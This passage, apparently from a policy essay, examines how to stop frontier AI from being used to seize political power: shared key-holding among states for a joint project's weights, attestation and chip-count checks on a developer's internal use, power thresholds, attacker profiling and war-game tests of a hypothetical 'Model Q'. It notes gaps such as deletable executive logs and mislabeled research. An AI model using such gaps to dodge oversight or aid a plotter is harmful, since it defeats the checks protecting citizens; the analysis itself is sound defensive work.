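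Suppose an American president wants to unlock the joint project's weights for an improper purpose and needs the agreement of five of the other eight founders. If each has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing and decides independently, the chance that at least five agree is about 0.04%. But suppose Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, always follow its lead. The president then needs only one of the remaining four, and the chance rises to 34%. Founders with more varied interests would make the lock much stronger, though they might also fail to agree when there was a good reason to open it.

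### Checking the developer's own use

Howard's rule requires someone to distinguish frontier AI research from everything else a company does. An engineer who asks Model Q to speed up a data pipeline may be improving a product or preparing the next training run, and is often doing both. The developer would have a strong incentive to call it product work.

Cryptographic attestations, which are signed records that let an outsider check what software a computer ran, could help. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that they are only as useful as the authority that verifies them, and that they suit a group of states with a shared authority better than a single regulator. Even a perfect record might show that Model Q ran for a million hours but not what it was working on.

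Limiting how much a company uses its unreleased models would be easier than limiting what it uses them for. Inspectors could check how many chips the company devotes to running them, and a cap on that number would slow both research and secret political planning. It would do much less to limit strategic advice, because a few copies of Model Q are enough to advise a plotter. Preventing that would require limits on insiders that the company's policies mostly lack, such as logs its chief executive can't delete.

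Limits are even harder to enforce once several organisations have the weights, but the largest models are hard to run in secret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and that most people will use such models through cloud companies, which can check customers and keep logs. An unlicensed start-up would therefore be easier to detect than a state or a developer with its own data centres.

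### Finding a test for power

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety policies companies had published by April 2026 set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A threshold for skills that confer power is harder to set because customers pay for those same skills.

Toh and Jain's system could put too many models in Tier 3, because any one of four ratings is enough to place a model there. If each rating placed a fifth of all useful models in Tier 3, and the ratings were independent, 59% would end up there (1 − 0.8⁴). The share would be lower if the ratings tended to pick out the same models. But by late 2026 many ordinary coding agents worked for hours with authority to change files and run programs, so the autonomy rating alone might put a large share of the market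 in Tier 3.

Zhang suggests that, before testing a model, evaluators describe the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the method also applies to a president or chief executive. Either would score very high on organisation, infrastructure and money, and could hire experts. Model Q would mostly add speed, secrecy and workers who don't object.

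A test for power could then measure what exclusive access is worth. In a series of political war games, one team would try to take over a fictional country while another defended its institutions. Evaluators would compare three conditions. The results might look like this:

| Who has Model Q | Plotters' success, if sharing protects | Plotters' success, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 10% | 10% |
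| Plotters only | 30% | 30% |
| Both teams | 12% | 29% |

In the middle column, the danger comes almost entirely from exclusive access, so the developer should share the model widely. In the right-hand column, sharing the model would help other plotters but do little for the defenders. A model that barely improved the plotters' chances would pass, however useful it was for business.

The evaluators would need about 60 games under each condition to tell 10% from 30% reliably, and many more to tell 10% from 12%. Players also don't risk their careers or lives, as real soldiers and officials would. And somebody would have to give the evaluators Model Q before its developer uses it for anything else.
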